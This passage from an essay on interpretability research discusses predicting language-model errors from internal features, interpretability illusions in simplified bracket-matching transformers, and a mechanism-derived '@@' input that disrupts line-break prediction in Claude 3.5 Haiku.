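Counterfactual simulation uses both a different location in the model and a different procedure from the earlier methods, so its success may not be due to the location. A fairer comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained the same kind of probe on the directions that hold a causal variable, such as the lower-bound check, and at the last token. These locations are the same for MMLU and one other task. On the six alterations where they differ, the probe on the causal variable averages 0.81 and the last-token probe averages 0.70. This is good evidence that features the model uses to reach its answer are better predictors of wrong answers on altered prompts.

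Using features that affect the answer is not enough to predict errors well, though. Value probing uses the same directions, and it averages only 0.745 over all ten alterations. The researchers also found features in earlier layers that had a strong causal effect on the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether its answer is right or wrong, in which case the features would not help tell the two apart.

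A good score can still mean many false alarms in practice, because the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With a score of 0.856, a threshold could catch 80% of the wrong answers but also flag 25% of the right ones. If a model is 91% accurate, it gives 90 wrong answers in 1,000. The threshold would flag 72 of those and about 228 right answers, so only about one in four flagged answers would be wrong. Counterfactual simulation is also slow because each answer requires many extra runs, so the researchers didn't try it on the 70-billion-parameter model.

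None of this tests whether a heuristic ensemble is more brittle than a general algorithm. The study starts from a solution researchers already know and checks whether the model still uses it. The model could compute the value "above the lower bound" with one exact comparison or with dozens of neurons that each respond to a range of prices, and the score could be the same.

### Accounts that hold only on familiar data

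Counterfactual simulation treats an answer as suspect if the model did not reach it through the known mechanism. This assumption would be wrong if the model also relies on features that researchers overlooked because they make no difference on familiar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that researchers can miss features in this way.

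Small two-layer transformers were trained on nested strings with 20 kinds of bracket, at most ten levels deep, and tested on predicting the right closing bracket. After `([]`, for example, the only possible closing bracket is `)`. The first layer learned to compute each bracket's depth, and an attention head in the second layer used the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a vector from the current position with a vector from each earlier one. To make these vectors easier to interpret, researchers often keep only the few directions along which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues did this with vectors from 1,000 training strings. They put the simplified vectors back into the model and compared its predictions with the original model's.

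With four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would therefore have predicted failures that do not occur.

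The missing detail seems to be the exact depth. The directions with the most variation include one that separates odd depths from even ones, which might be enough for some strings. Suppose a head can only distinguish odd depths from even ones. After `([]`, it needs the bracket at depth 1, and it succeeds because `(` is the only opening bracket at an odd depth. After `([{}]`, it needs `(` again, but it would pick `{`, which is also at an odd depth (3) and is more recent. It would then predict `}` instead of `)`.

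A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's attention pattern with one that attends only to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original often ranked the right bracket highest but gave too much attention to others. This simplification didn't depend on any sample of data, so a more varied sample would not have prevented the error.

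They found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They simplified one attention head, which seems to be an induction head, and looked at predictions for words that had appeared earlier in the code. In Java, the language of the training data, 75% of these predictions stayed the same, compared with as few as 61% in other languages. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other cues to the right bracket. These are all small models, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

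The catalogue of heuristics in Llama3-8B is also a simplified account based on familiar sums, so we can't infer that the full model will fail on every unfamiliar sum the catalogued rules don't cover.

### Designing an input that misleads the model

A stricter test of a mechanism is to use it to construct an input on which the model fails. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did this for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). In text with a fixed line width, the model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. It receives tokens, not letters, so it can't read the length directly from its input. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, the word needs nine characters,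 so the model should start a new line.

The count comes from several attention heads, each of which makes a rough estimate. They roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average token length, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Each head covers a different range of distances. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Here too, partial rules combine to give a good answer. The model adapted to every line width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters. When they replaced the model's count with one from another position in a line, its decision to break the line changed, which shows that the model uses the count.

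To find a weakness, Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the same heads do in other kinds of text. In listings of code changes, some of the heads attend to the marker `@@` instead of the previous line break, which makes sense because the code on such a line starts after the marker. They then inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the marker as well as the line break, and the probability of a new line fell substantially from 0.79.

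They also inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a new line usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly ones used in code or as separators, such as `>>`, disrupted the prediction much more. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to be more disruptive, as we would expect if the account is right.

Like the one-digit lookahead forecast for carries, this shows that researchers can derive a specific failure from a mechanism. They had to study the heads outside the line-breaking task, a sensible precaution given the bracket results. A tester who knew nothing about the heads could have found the same weakness by trying the 180 pairs, but the mechanism gave researchers a reason to try `@@` early and an explanation of why it works. We can infer little from the experiment about how often Haiku miscounts in ordinary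 text, where such markers rarely appear mid-sentence.

### Should we judge explanations by their predictions?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that explanations of a model's internals could count as evaluations of the model if they met scientific standards. An explanation should be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove it wrong, and reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on different inputs. It should also predict failures that no existing test has revealed.

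The paper rates four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, with a pass for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into a large set of features, fail on reproducibility. In one case, a feature that researchers linked to refusals in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text. Attention patterns fail all three standards.

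The standards are reasonable, but the paper doesn't explain how it arrived at each rating, and the one for attention looks too harsh. Li and colleagues used attention heads to predict, with modest success, which bracket rule a model would follow, and Gurnee and colleagues found `@@` by studying attention heads. A better way to apply the standards is to rate specific claims. The claim "Inserting `@@` will make the model miss a line break" was confirmed when tested, and it is much easier to refute than "These heads count characters" is by itself.

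The paper similarly argues that researchers who explain failures by the geometry of a model's internal activity have to say in advance which quantity they will measure, because several different changes in geometry could fit the same failure afterwards. Counterfactual simulation meets this requirement because it produces a number for each answer before anyone marks the answer.

### When a correlation is enough

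Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. By contrast, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that simply observing attention patterns is enough to predict how small transformers behave on unfamiliar bracket strings.

These findings are compatible because the researchers had different information. In the later and larger bracket study, Li and colleagues could check their signs against other models' answers to the unfamiliar strings. The probes on Llama were trained only on familiar prompts. They depended on a link between internal activity and right answers that nobody had checked on the altered prompts, and that link mostly disappeared when the prompts used a new currency symbol.

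A correlational sign is therefore usable when we have many comparable models or a sample of marked answers to the new kind of input. It also takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to understand the task. A causal variable is the better choice when we have only one model and no marked answers to the new inputs, but know a step the model has to get right. When we have neither a known step nor marked answers, as with an open-ended question in an unfamiliar format, the model's own probability may be the best guide, even though it becomes less reliable when accuracy falls.

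Arithmetic in Llama3-8B is a difficult case for the causal approach. The obvious steps to check are the digits of the answer and the carries, but when Baeumel and colleagues swapped digit circuits, the model often didn't give the expected answer. Counterfactual simulation needs swaps that nearly always work on verified prompts, because otherwise we learn little from a failed swap about the answer we are checking. If the model combines hundreds of partial rules, there may be no single step we can check to tell whether the answer is right.
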